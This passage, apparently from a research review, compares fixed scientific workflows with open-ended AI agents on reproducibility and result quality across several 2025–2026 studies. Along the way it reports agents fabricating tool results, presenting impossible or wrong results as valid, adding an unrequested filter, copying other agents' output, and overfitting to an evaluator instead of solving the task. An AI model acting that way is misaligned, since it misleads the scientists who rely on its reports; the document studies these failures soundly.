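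Other studies have found more serious cases. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), an astrophysics case study, found that without enough context the agent failed mainly by writing valid code that computed incorrect results. On some tasks it reported physically impossible estimates as valid. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent proposing a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, while the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy but kept its answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* also describes models that skip the tool call and make up its result.

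Agents often have the information they need to catch such errors. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs, mostly on general question-answering tasks, and found that 72% contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tested agents on 100 research tasks, argues that something outside the run should check whether the method supports the conclusion. A harness can do part of this by refusing a report when a required step is missing from the log. For the leptoquark task, someone would first have had to specify the required cuts, but the user had asked only for reasonable ones.

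## Does the same question get the same answer twice?

An open-ended agent may change its method between two runs of the same request. The geneticist's agent, for example, might draw equal numbers of people from each population on one run and skip that step on the next. How much this matters depends on which kind of reproducibility she wants, and scientists use the term in at least three senses.

She might want identical reruns, where the same request on the same data returns the same numbers. She might want the same method applied to new data. If she adds chromosome 6 next month, the system should analyze it the same way it analyzed chromosomes 1 to 5, so that any difference comes from the chromosome and not the analysis. Or she might want agreement among methods, where several defensible analyses of the same data support the same conclusion.

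A system can offer one of these kinds of consistency without the others. A script with a mistake in it gives identical results on every rerun and applies the same mistaken method to new data. Software can measure whether different methods agree but can't guarantee that they will, because agreement depends on the data and the question.

### The photoluminescence study

Photoluminescence is the light that a material gives off after another light source excites it. Adamidis and colleagues, who work in Crete, built their typed tool for a doctoral student who studies it in thin semiconductor films. She records a spectrum at each of 21 excitation powers, fits a curve to the emission peak, and asks how the peak intensity I grows with the power P:

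I = aP^b

If the exponent b is 1, doubling the power doubles the light. One measurement campaign used to take her about two weeks, mostly because her licensed software stores each power level in a separate workbook and she had to repeat the same operations in every one.

The developers wrote a first version of the analysis from their own assumptions. They then asked her 30 questions over two sessions, and seven of her answers contradicted that version. The table shows six of these contradictions.

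| Decision | First version of the tool | The researcher's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the fitted peak | Lorentzian curve | Voigt curve, which blends a Lorentzian with a Gaussian |
| Range of wavelengths to fit | The same at every power | Wider at high power, narrower at low power |
| Lowest acceptable fit quality (R², where 1 is perfect) | 0.95 | About 0.90, judged by eye |
| Peak intensity | Area under the fitted curve | Raw count at the highest point |
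| Power law | One fit across all powers | Two fits, split near 10 microwatts |
| Outliers | Removed automatically | Kept |

She had refined this routine over four years, and nobody had written it down. The final tool runs it in minutes using 22 typed functions, and the exponent it computes matches her manual result to within 0.02.

Adamidis and colleagues express the design as R = T(D, x), where the tool T takes the data D and the parameters x that the model chose, and returns the result R. Two runs with the same D and x give the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences in the tool's arithmetic. Any other variation between runs on the same data must come from the model's choice of x.

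To test this, they exported one dataset to a plain file and gave it to four systems, four times each, with the same everyday request. One was their own platform. The others were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they used through paid subscriptions that let the models write and run code.

| | Typed tool | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
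| Exponent b | 1.025 every time | 0.899 to 1.000 | 1.001 to 1.025 | About 0.24, from invalid fits |
| Spread in peak intensity | Under 0.01% | 54.8% | 30.1% | Not applicable |
| Average time per run | 34 s | 4 min 21 s | 5 min 15 s | 1 min 50 s |

Two of the typed tool's output files were identical byte for byte, and a third differed by one digit in the fifth decimal place of a single coefficient. GPT-5.5 found one emission peak on its first run and two on each of the others, and it changed how it subtracted the background. Claude always found one peak, but in most runs it was the wrong one, and the range of wavelengths it fitted changed every time. Gemini missed a unit conversion in all four runs and fitted the wrong part of the spectrum.

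A researcher who compared only the exponents would have missed much of this. Claude's four exponents lie within 0.024 of one another, less than the fit's uncertainty of ±0.027, so Claude would appear to agree with itself and with the tool. GPT-5.5's exponents span 0.101. If the student used it to analyse two samples in separate sessions, she couldn't tell whether a difference of 0.1 came from the materials or from the sessions. This is the practical problem with an agent that may not apply the same method to new data, although Adamidis and colleagues reran only one dataset and did not test it directly.

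### What a fair control would be

The study covers one dataset from one instrument, and the people who ran it had built one of the four systems. Four runs is also a small sample. If the model picked a different parameter one time in three, all four runs would still match about 20% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the typed tool contained the student's procedure, while the three commercial models were given only a short request. The tool therefore had two advantages, because it contained the procedure and ran it from fixed code, and the comparison doesn't show which one made the difference. Adamidis and colleagues claim only that the commercial systems were not reproducible "on this task under standard usage conditions". That is useful to know, because many scientists upload a file and describe what they want in a sentence or two.

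A fair control would separate the effect of the interviews from the effect of reusing fixed code. In one condition, the commercial models would receive the student's answers to all 30 questions and write their own code. In another, each model would write one script, which the researchers would save and rerun without the model. They would use several datasets and reword the request between runs, since a typed tool can still receive different parameters when the wording changes. Someone other than the developers would decide which runs were valid. If the models given the student's answers produced the same exponent, within the fit uncertainty, the interviews would account for most of the consistency.

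The closest thing to this control is in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). It gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied whether soccer referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players, and let the agents deviate where they saw a reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's but were not identical, and running a regression on a table of players differs from fitting peaks in a spectrum. Still, a written procedure would probably have closed much of the gap in the photoluminescence test.

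### Fixed steps with new code each time

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, ran a larger test in which people set the steps and the models wrote the code for each step. The models worked with data on 3,718 public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They had to combine 12 annual files, mark the reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, fit a regression of that rate on the number of appointments, and draw a plot.

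Cui and Alexander used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They asked for either one script covering all five steps or a separate script for each step. They also tried four settings for temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

Almost all the output had the right columns, data types and ranges, so it would have passed a schema check. But runs with identical settings gave different numbers, even at temperature zero, and the regression slope varied in both sign and size. Most runs matched a human analyst's finding that the relationship was not statistically significant. A few single-script configurations produced results that could have led someone to report a significant relationship.

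The differences arose mainly in preparing the data. Models sorted tied records differently, so they didn't always count the same appointment as a person's first. They also handled records without an organisation's name differently, and some left out whole files. The models matched the human analyst more often on the regression, which left less to interpretation.

The separate scripts failed more often than the single one, because an error in one step stopped all the later steps. Gemini Flash 3 completed all of the single-script runs but none of the separate-script runs, because its second script always mishandled a file path. An agent that could read the error message would probably have fixed that. The sorting produced no error message, so the agent would have had less help with it.

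Cui and Alexander tested one task, and they point out that an answer that differs from the human analyst's isn't necessarily wrong. But the models' answers varied between runs even though people had written the five steps and their order in advance, because the models wrote new code for each step every time. A fixed order of steps gives identical reruns only if the content of each step is also fixed.

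### Choosing from a menu

Typed tools fix what each step does, but the model still chooses which tool to use and sets its parameters. Yang, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *ChatSpatial*, measured how much those choices vary. Their platform has 20 typed tools, which offer more than 60 methods for analysing spatial transcriptomics data. These data record how active each gene is at many points across a slice of tissue.

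Yang and colleagues gave eight requests to three small models, ten times each, at a temperature of 1.0. The models picked the expected kind of tool in all 240 trials. Adamidis and colleagues cite this as support for typed tools, but Yang and colleagues call it "an expected result", because they had written each request to point clearly to one tool. They think a vague request, such as one for help understanding how a tissue is organised, would probably lower the score.

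Parameters varied more. Consistency was 75.7% where the schema listed the allowed values, such as method names, and 58.3% where it accepted any text. On the listed values, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.8% and GPT-5 Mini 58.3%. Yang and colleagues describe the 75.7% as consistency across models, but it is also the mean of those three scores, so it may show how often each model agreed with itself. If so, agreement between models could be lower.

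Changing a parameter can change the method. One of the platform's tools estimates the mix of cell types at each point, using an algorithm that the model selects from a list. Even if every algorithm on the list gives the same result when rerun, a researcher who asks the same question twice may get two different algorithms. The photoluminescence tool has little of this problem because it contains one person's procedure. A tool that serves a whole field has to offer choices, and the model can choose differently each time.

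Yang and colleagues also asked the same models to write Python code for the eight tasks. On the six tasks that suited Python, 41.7% of Gemini's scripts and 15.0% of Claude's had syntax errors, and GPT-5 Mini wrote no code for five of the eight tasks. The models had no documentation or examples. These results are weak evidence about open-ended agents, which can find and correct syntax errors by running their scripts.

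### A workflow built by an agent

Open-ended agents sometimes give consistent answers. Sochat and Milroy (2026), in *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, had an agent build a variant-calling workflow, which finds the places where sequenced DNA differs from a reference genome. The agent ran on one of Google's Gemini models and had DNA data from three samples and a catalogue of ready-made steps for the workflow engine Snakemake. It chose the steps, wrote the workflow file and ran it, one step at a time.

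Sochat and Milroy compared the final list of variants with the list from a workflow they had written by hand, using the same versions of the main programs. Their methods section describes 20 runs, but the results cover 21. Of these, 19 produced a usable list, and 18 matched the handwritten workflow's list exactly (95% of usable runs and 86% of all runs).

The exception called the variants correctly, then added a quality filter that nobody had requested. Judging by the published scores, the filter removed 230 variants that were in the reference, about a third of the total. Some geneticists would also filter at this point, and Sochat and Milroy accept that an output unlike their reference may be "merely different and still correct". But the geneticist comparing this run with another might mistake the missing variants for a biological difference.

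The workflows varied far more than their results. The 20 runs that produced a workflow used 10 different layouts and 7 different sequences of scientific operations, with between 3 and 11 steps per workflow. Most of this variation was in how the agent named and grouped the steps, which didn't affect the list of variants.

The photoluminescence models did not do as well, probably because more decisions were left open. Variant calling has a standard order of operations, and Sochat and Milroy took their pipeline from a tutorial, so the model had probably seen many like it. The ready-made steps also fixed much of the detail. The doctoral student's routine was unpublished, so the photoluminescence models had to guess at it. Sochat and Milroy tested only one short workflow with one model, and they say 21 runs are too few to reveal rare failures.

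### Why reruns still differ

A model that picks each token at random will give varying answers to the same question. The answers often still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though the model then always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the cause to the servers that run the models.

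Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears when it rounds the sum. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how its chips divide up long sums. The batch size changes with traffic, so the sums come out very slightly different. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from there.

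The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

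This slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later version in SGLang, another program for running models. That version can also repeat an answer at temperatures above zero, because the user can fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw.

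The September 2025 work showed that the model itself can produce identical output on reruns, at least for people who control the server. They must also keep the model, software and hardware the same, and the input has to match exactly, including every tool result in an agent's context. Even with deterministic inference, new data changes the input, so the model may use a different method, which it will then repeat on identical reruns.

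The output of the scientific programs can vary too. Those that simulated the leptoquark collisions draw random numbers, so their results change unless someone fixes the seed. A fixed workflow can store the seed among its parameters, and the provenance record will then include it. But running only one seed doesn't show how much a result depends on chance, so a careful analyst tries several.

Updates are harder to control. Cui and Alexander call their results a snapshot because companies keep changing their models. A typed tool reduces this problem, since a new model only has to choose the same parameters as the old one. The tool's own software can also change, and Yang and colleagues promise repeatable execution only while the underlying package versions stay fixed.

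### Repeating a mistake exactly

The strongest case against fixed workflows is that they can give the same wrong answer every time. If Adamidis and colleagues had never interviewed the doctoral student, the first version of their workflow, with its wrong peak shape and single power-law fit, would have produced the same exponent on all four runs and earned a perfect score on their own test. Reruns can't catch an error that every run repeats. Gemini also made the same mistake in all four of its runs and gave similar, worthless exponents.

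Disagreement between runs can serve as a warning. When GPT-5.5 found one peak and then two, the student had a reason to look at the spectrum. A typed tool gives no such warning, so people have to look for its mistakes before they rely on it. Adamidis and colleagues needed at most three half-hour interviews to specify a tool and about an hour to write it. They say most of the effort went into checking the results against real data and correcting the method.

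A well-tested tool can still fail on data unlike its test data. The same group built a second tool that measures surface patterns in electron microscope images, using the calibration of one microscope. Another microscope of the same model would need different values. The published schema has fields for the image and its magnification but not for the instrument, so the tool would probably accept an image from the wrong microscope and return the wrong spacing.

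People can correct a mistake in a fixed workflow once. The seven corrections apply to every later run, and the student can rerun her old analyses with them. When an agent writes new code each time, there is no single place to make the correction.

### Different methods, different conclusions

A fixed workflow also hides choices that other competent people would have made differently. The evidence comes from many-analyst studies, in which independent teams analyse the same data to answer the same question. In the best-known one, published in 2018, 20 of 29 teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players in the red-card data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) also cites 73 teams who disagreed even on the direction of an effect in social policy, and 164 finance teams whose estimates differed by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single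 analysis.

Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on the finance study. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for one fund and asked each to test six hypotheses. The agents worked in isolated containers because, in trial runs without containers, some had copied other agents' output. One hypothesis concerned whether trading volume was rising. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both measures are defensible, and a fixed workflow would have used only one.

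For volume, the spread came almost entirely from the choice of measure. The middle half of all estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but among agents that had chosen the same measure, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points. For market efficiency, estimates stayed widely spread even among agents that had made the same main choice.

Running more agents would not necessarily reveal every reasonable method. All 50 agents that used Claude Opus 4.6 chose the same type of measure for market efficiency, while 87% of those that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose another. Agreement among agents using the same model may therefore reflect only that model's tendencies. None of the 150 agents used an approach that 58% of the human finance teams had taken, though Gao and Xiao think their instructions may have steered the agents away from it. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread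 of their answers almost unchanged. The agents converged when they saw the five top-rated reports, but largely by copying them.

The way a task is described can also bias the answer. Bertran and colleagues ran about 5,000 analyses on three datasets and varied the task description. The share of agents that judged a hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical instructions and those that encouraged a search for favourable results. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect. Someone who reruns an agent until it gives a welcome answer could therefore report an analysis that looks sound on its own.

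Fixed code can expose these choices if it includes more than one analysis path, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Gao and Xiao built one with agents: one lists the options at each decision, another rejects the invalid ones, a third writes a deterministic script that runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the script. They applied it to ten published studies, at a cost of $28 to $96 each, and first reproduced the main estimate of every study. They then counted how many of the valid combinations gave a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. In two studies none did, and in the other eight only some did. So a finding could be reproduced with its original method and still depend heavily on that method. However, an AI agent decided which combinations were valid, and the ten studies were not a random sample.

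Adamidis and colleagues did a very small version of the same exercise in the photoluminescence study. They refitted their data with a Lorentzian curve and a different range of wavelengths, without removing spikes, and got an exponent of 1.036 instead of 1.025. The difference is well within the fit uncertainty, so the student's conclusion doesn't seem to depend on those choices. Yang and colleagues repeated a published study of oral cancer with different algorithms and recovered its main finding about which cells gather at the edge of a tumour, but the signal for two types of immune cell was weaker.

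A multiverse covers only the options someone thought to include. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues recovered 1,120 items from agents' analyses and found that about a third did not fit their fixed list of decisions. One unlisted decision changed a conclusion. An open-ended agent may come across such a decision by chance, but a fixed workflow will make it the same way on every run until someone notices it.

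## Which design produces better scientific results?

Consistency alone does not make a design better, because a fixed workflow can give the same wrong answer on every run. Few studies directly test which design gives better results. Most benchmarks for scientific agents compare agents with one another and use a fixed workflow only to supply the correct answers.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

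If a fixed workflow and an open-ended agent get different scores, the difference may have nothing to do with the design. A fair comparison would hold five things equal:

- The model. If the workflow has a slot for a model, the same model should fill the slot and run the agent.
- The tools. Both sides should have the same programs, in the same versions, and the same reference data.
- The written method. A workflow contains what its authors know about the analysis, so the agent should get the same knowledge in writing.
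- The budget. Both sides should get the same money, computing time or number of attempts. The hours that people spend writing the workflow also belong in its budget, spread over the number of times they will use it.
- The grading. Graders shouldn't know which design produced a result, and neither side should have built the answer key.

Each side also needs several runs, since one good result may be luck. The photoluminescence study, for example, falls short on the written method.

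### Standard pipelines

Many bioinformatics analyses follow a standard procedure. Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) built ten such tasks for *BioAgent Bench*, such as finding the mutation that causes cystic fibrosis in a family or identifying the virus in a sick dolphin's faeces. The agent received a written goal, the data and the required output format, and ran in a general-purpose coding harness with no task-specific features.

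Agents with the best models finished most of the work. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all the required steps, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The harness also affected how many steps agents completed. The table gives the percentage that some of the models completed in Codex CLI and in OpenCode, another developer's harness.

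| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.6 | 68.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 82.5 | 75.0 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 12.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.0 | 62.9 |

A study that put a fixed workflow beside Qwen3-Coder in Codex CLI would make agents look useless, and the cause would be the harness.

These figures measure completion, and a finished run can still be wrong. Fa and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the grader and told it to put completion ahead of correct results. *Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind ChatSpatial) reports completion and agreement with the expected result separately for four agents on the same ten tasks. A plain agent loop produced a final result on nine tasks but matched the expected result on only two, while an agent with a harness for biomedical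 work finished all ten and matched on eight. A mismatch isn't always an error, though, because only four of the ten tasks have an answer that a grader can mark as simply right or wrong.

Fa and colleagues then altered the inputs in three ways, with one run per task for each change. First, they corrupted some of the files. The agent noticed on seven tasks but did not always stop. On three of the seven it looked for a way around the problem, such as a different analysis or a fresh download, and on a fourth it kept going until a program failed. On the cystic fibrosis task, the scrambled family records contradicted the request, but the agent carried on and reported incorrect results.

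Second, they added decoy files, which the agent wrongly used on two tasks. In one, it took every file with a certain ending and so included the genome of an unrelated organism. In the other, it searched a virus database when the task was about bacteria.

Third, they put 800 to 1,900 words of related but useless background in front of the request. The agent completed 28% fewer steps on average, and on three tasks its completion rate fell from 100% to zero. On one task the rate rose by 75 percentage points, which shows how unreliable a single run can be.

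A fixed workflow would have avoided some of these failures. If its designers specify the input files and database, decoys won't affect it, and neither will background text unless a model reads that text to fill in a form. But the workflow catches corrupted data only if someone wrote a check for it, so a file with plausible structure and scrambled contents could pass through. An agent that looks at the data could do better, and on some tasks it did.

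Fa and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 four times on each task except the largest and compared the lists of genes, variants or species it reported. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The index was 1.0 for finding the cystic fibrosis mutation and 0.004 for comparing bacterial genomes. The paper gives an average of 0.43, but that seems to count the task without repeats as zero, and the other nine average 0.48. Fa and colleagues expect agents to become more stable when people fix the software versions, parameters and reference data in advance, as they already do in a fixed workflow.

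### Longer workflows

The BioAgent Bench tasks need about six tools each. Yang, Fan and colleagues built a harder test, BioWorkflow Bench, from public Galaxy workflows. Its 35 test tasks need 13 tools on average and up to 28. Agents running on GPT-5.5 had to build a Galaxy workflow, run it on a public server, repair what failed and collect the outputs. The models in the earlier Galaxy tests could not learn from their errors in this way.

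The final score combines two parts:

Final = 0.6 × Workflow + 0.4 × Biology

The Workflow score measures whether the agent built and ran the requested process, and the Biology score measures whether the outputs match the intended analysis. Yang, Fan and colleagues compared eight agents, but they estimated six of the overall scores from smaller runs. The other two agents ran all 35 tasks, after practising on 26 training tasks and keeping written lessons from them. One kept a single instruction of about 850 tokens. The other, the researchers' own agent, kept more than two dozen files, about 33,700 tokens in all, on topics such as checking inputs and repairing failed jobs.

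| Task size | Tasks | Single instruction | Library of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 0.842 | 0.775 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.698 | 0.657 |
| Long | 10 | 0.306 | 0.318 |
| Extra long | 10 | 0.309 | 0.392 |
| All | 35 | 0.495 | 0.501 |

The overall gap between the two agents is too small to mean much. Both do much worse on long tasks than on small ones. This fits the earlier calculation, in which small error rates add up over many steps.

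The agents typically failed by choosing a tool the server lacked, connecting the wrong type of data to a step, or leaving out branches of the analysis. Yang, Fan and colleagues describe one extra-long task that used Hi-C data, a record of which parts of a genome lie close together, to help people correct a draft genome. The agent with the library found the failed job, changed only the faulty branch and ran the workflow again. Its final workflow ran but was a compact version of the expert one that left out some branches. Several other agents used more tokens and never got a workflow to run.

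The agent with the library used 27.5 million tokens and took 57 minutes per task, not counting its training. A finished Galaxy workflow uses no tokens when it runs.

### What an expert pipeline would have scored

For the geneticist, the obvious alternative to an agent is an existing, tested pipeline. Neither benchmark includes a score for one, but how the researchers built the answer keys gives a good idea of what that score would be.

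Each BioAgent Bench task has a reference pipeline, which would score 100% on completion. Where the answer key is the pipeline's own output, the pipeline would also match the expected result, even if that output were wrong. A few tasks have an independent answer. One uses simulated data, so the researchers know the true counts. Another is checked against a published catalogue of trusted variants in one person's DNA, and a standard pipeline would probably match most but not all of the catalogue.

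BioWorkflow Bench grades agents against hidden expert workflows, so those workflows would themselves score close to 1.0 unless the public server failed or a tool had changed. The best agent scored 0.50. The comparison favors the experts, whose workflows had been reviewed and refined, while the agent started from a description and was told not to search the web or consult the public workflow collections. That restriction makes sense in a test of whether agents can build workflows, but a sensible scientist would look for a published workflow first.

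A more realistic rival would be a system in which a model finds the published workflow and fills in its input form. Such a system can't be more accurate than the model is at filling in forms, and the best model in the 1000 Genomes test filled in 83% of them correctly. The scientist's review would catch some of the errors, but 83% is a better estimate than 100% for the accuracy of an expert pipeline that gets its inputs from a model.

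### Research without a settled method

Some research has no standard pipeline because nobody knows yet which experiment will work. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI first released in 2024, automates machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper. Version 1 began with a template, a folder of working code that a person had written for one topic, such as a simple training run for the small language model nanoGPT. According to Sakana AI, the folder also held style files and section headings for the paper. The system proposed changes to this code, ran the experiments, wrote the paper and reviewed it.

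Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, removed the templates because someone had to write a new one for every topic. The two versions differ in several ways:

| | Version 1 (2024) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Human-written code for the topic | A general request for research ideas |
| Ideas | Changes to the existing code | Proposals like a paper's abstract, which the system checks against published work |
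| Experiments | One line, each change building on the last | A tree of attempts that run in parallel |
| Check on figures | None by a vision model | A vision model marks faulty plots |
| Outside review | None | Three papers submitted to a workshop |

In version 2, the model writes a plan and a program for each node of the tree, and the system runs the program. If the program crashes or the vision model rejects its plots, the system labels the node buggy and may try to repair it later. Another model chooses which working node to develop further. Yamada and colleagues divided the search into four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see whether it matters. The first stage has to produce the working program that a template would have supplied. The model can't reorder the stages, so version 2 is freer than version 1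 but still has a fixed outline.

Yamada and colleagues sent three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One got an average score of 6.33, in roughly the top 45% of submissions, and would have passed the final review if a person had written it. It reported a negative result about a way of training models to combine what they have learned. The reviewers liked the honest reporting but wanted a better explanation of why the method might have worked. The team found other problems, including inaccurate captions and a possible overlap between datasets.

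The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If each of the three papers had that chance, one or none would be accepted 22% of the time. If each had only a 10% chance, at least one would be accepted 27% of the time. One acceptance is therefore consistent with a system that writes average workshop papers and with one that writes much worse ones.

It is unclear whether dropping the templates helped, because Yamada and colleagues changed the starting point, the search and the models together, and nobody sent version 1's papers to human reviewers. A template should make failures rarer because it gives the model a tested baseline, but version 2 can work on topics that have no template. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes a system that now has a focused mode, which starts from human-written templates, and an open-ended mode, which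 doesn't, so the developers did not treat the freer design as a replacement for the templated one.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches for new mathematics and algorithms with a fixed loop. It belongs to a family of methods called code evolution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, describe how such a loop usually works:

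1. Ordinary code picks some earlier programs from a database, favouring high scores and variety, and puts them in the model's prompt.
2. The model writes a new program.
3. A fixed evaluator runs the program and scores it.
4. Ordinary code stores the program with its score, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out.

If D is the database, s is the evaluator and p is the new program, one round is:

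p ~ model(prompt, sample(D))

D ← select(D ∪ {(p, s(p))})

In AlphaEvolve, the model supplies only the program p. It can't skip the evaluator, call another tool or end the search, so AlphaEvolve is a fixed workflow even though p can be almost any program.

One problem given to AlphaEvolve is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The model writes a program that outputs the centres and radii. The evaluator checks that no circles overlap or cross the edge, then returns the sum. According to Smith (2026) in *The Little Scientist*, AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and set a new record on about 20%.

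### Simpler loops

AlphaEvolve's results show that the whole system works, but not which part is responsible. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by comparing code evolution with two much simpler methods. The first samples many programs from the same prompt, with no memory between attempts, and keeps the best-scoring one. The second generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random few of those that ran, regardless of score, and generates another batch.

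AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so the comparison on mathematical problems used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. All the methods got the same prompt and budget. The table shows how often each simple method matched or beat the system it was compared with.

| Problems | Budget for each | Rival | Independent attempts | Successive batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
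| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 10 optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

This is the best controlled study in this section, though it isn't perfect. On the mathematical problems, the simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve mixed it with two cheaper Gemini models, as it is designed to do. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost. One of its developers helped with the runs, so a bad setup is less likely to explain its scores.

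Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve on the circle problem with two prompts. Its default prompt includes expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners and using particular optimisation software. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. A developer who gave hints to only one of two systems could easily credit that system's better results to its search method.

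The definition of the problem mattered even more. For one mathematical bound, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the study improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the first.

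AlphaEvolve still did much better on one problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It found 593, compared with 438 for the simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. AlphaEvolve probably had a far larger budget and more expert knowledge in its setup, so this gap can't be credited to its loop either.

### The Little Scientist

Smith, an independent researcher, tested a different kind of fixed process, which made a model follow the scientific method. In each round, the model had to write a hypothesis, predict a numerical score, write the code, run the test and compare the result with its prediction. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem.

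The task was to write a program that finds motifs, the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. Smith measured success by how often the program's motif scored a real binding sequence above a decoy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 132 proteins, the best program averaged 0.842 and ran 11 times faster than STREME, a standard tool that averaged 0.803.

Smith then asked whether the scientific method had produced this result. He registered his plan in advance and removed parts of the process in ten conditions, each with ten runs of 15 rounds. For comparison, he collected 202 single attempts by fresh agents and calculated the expected best score from 15 of them. Every condition used the same model, GLM-4.7, and the same evaluator.

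| Condition | Average training score |
|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 |
| No prescribed method | 0.846 |
| Minimal prompt: the problem, the interface, a starting program and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Best of 15 single attempts, full-method prompt | 0.846 |
| Best of 15 single attempts, prompt without the method | 0.846 |

The full process did worse than 15 independent attempts and used 111 million tokens per run, compared with about 15 million. The model's predictions of its own scores did not help either. Scores fell within the predicted range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the condition, and the predictions did not improve during a run.

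The minimal prompt had the best training score, but the approaches were nearly equal on a separate test with 53 proteins. The best program from the full method scored 0.877, the best from the minimal prompt 0.874 and the best single attempt 0.876. In one run without a prescribed method, the training score kept rising while the separate test score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, because the model had learned to satisfy the evaluator instead of finding motifs.

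Smith concludes that automated research is sampling and selection from what the model already learned in training. That is a broad claim to base on one task and one model, GLM-4.7, which wasn't among the strongest even in BioAgent Bench. A stronger model might get more out of its own hypotheses. With ten runs per condition, the study could detect only differences of about 0.063 or more, so it can't show which parts of the method hurt the results and which were harmless. It does show that the full process cost a lot and didn't improve the results on this task.

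### Loop, problem statement or evaluator

The loop contributed the least to the results in these experiments. Successive batches usually beat independent attempts, and the minimal loop beat single attempts on the training score, so letting the model see earlier work can help. Neither study found that building a more elaborate system around this feedback was worthwhile.

The problem statement had a larger effect, as the circle hints and the rewritten bound show, and people wrote both. A system that keeps the problem fixed can search only within what its authors have defined, however freely the model writes code.

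The evaluator determines which results the search rewards. Smith's first search stalled after 49 consecutive runs without an accepted improvement. It used artificial data, and the system deleted the feedback showing which cases had failed, so the model had no access to it. Progress resumed after he fixed both problems, but he also changed the prompt, so he can't separate the effects.

A noisy evaluator can also pick the wrong winner. Gideoni and colleagues used several systems to design agents for answering competition mathematics questions. The chosen designs lost more than 10% in accuracy on a new exam, compared with the questions used to choose them. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about 5%, and beat the designs that the searches had picked. Luck in the selection can explain the difference between the two losses. Their figures imply that a score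 based on three passes through the exam has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If 50 designs were equally good, the highest of 50 such scores would overstate the winner's true accuracy by about 5 points.

The same thing would happen to an open-ended agent that ran many analyses and kept the one with the best score.

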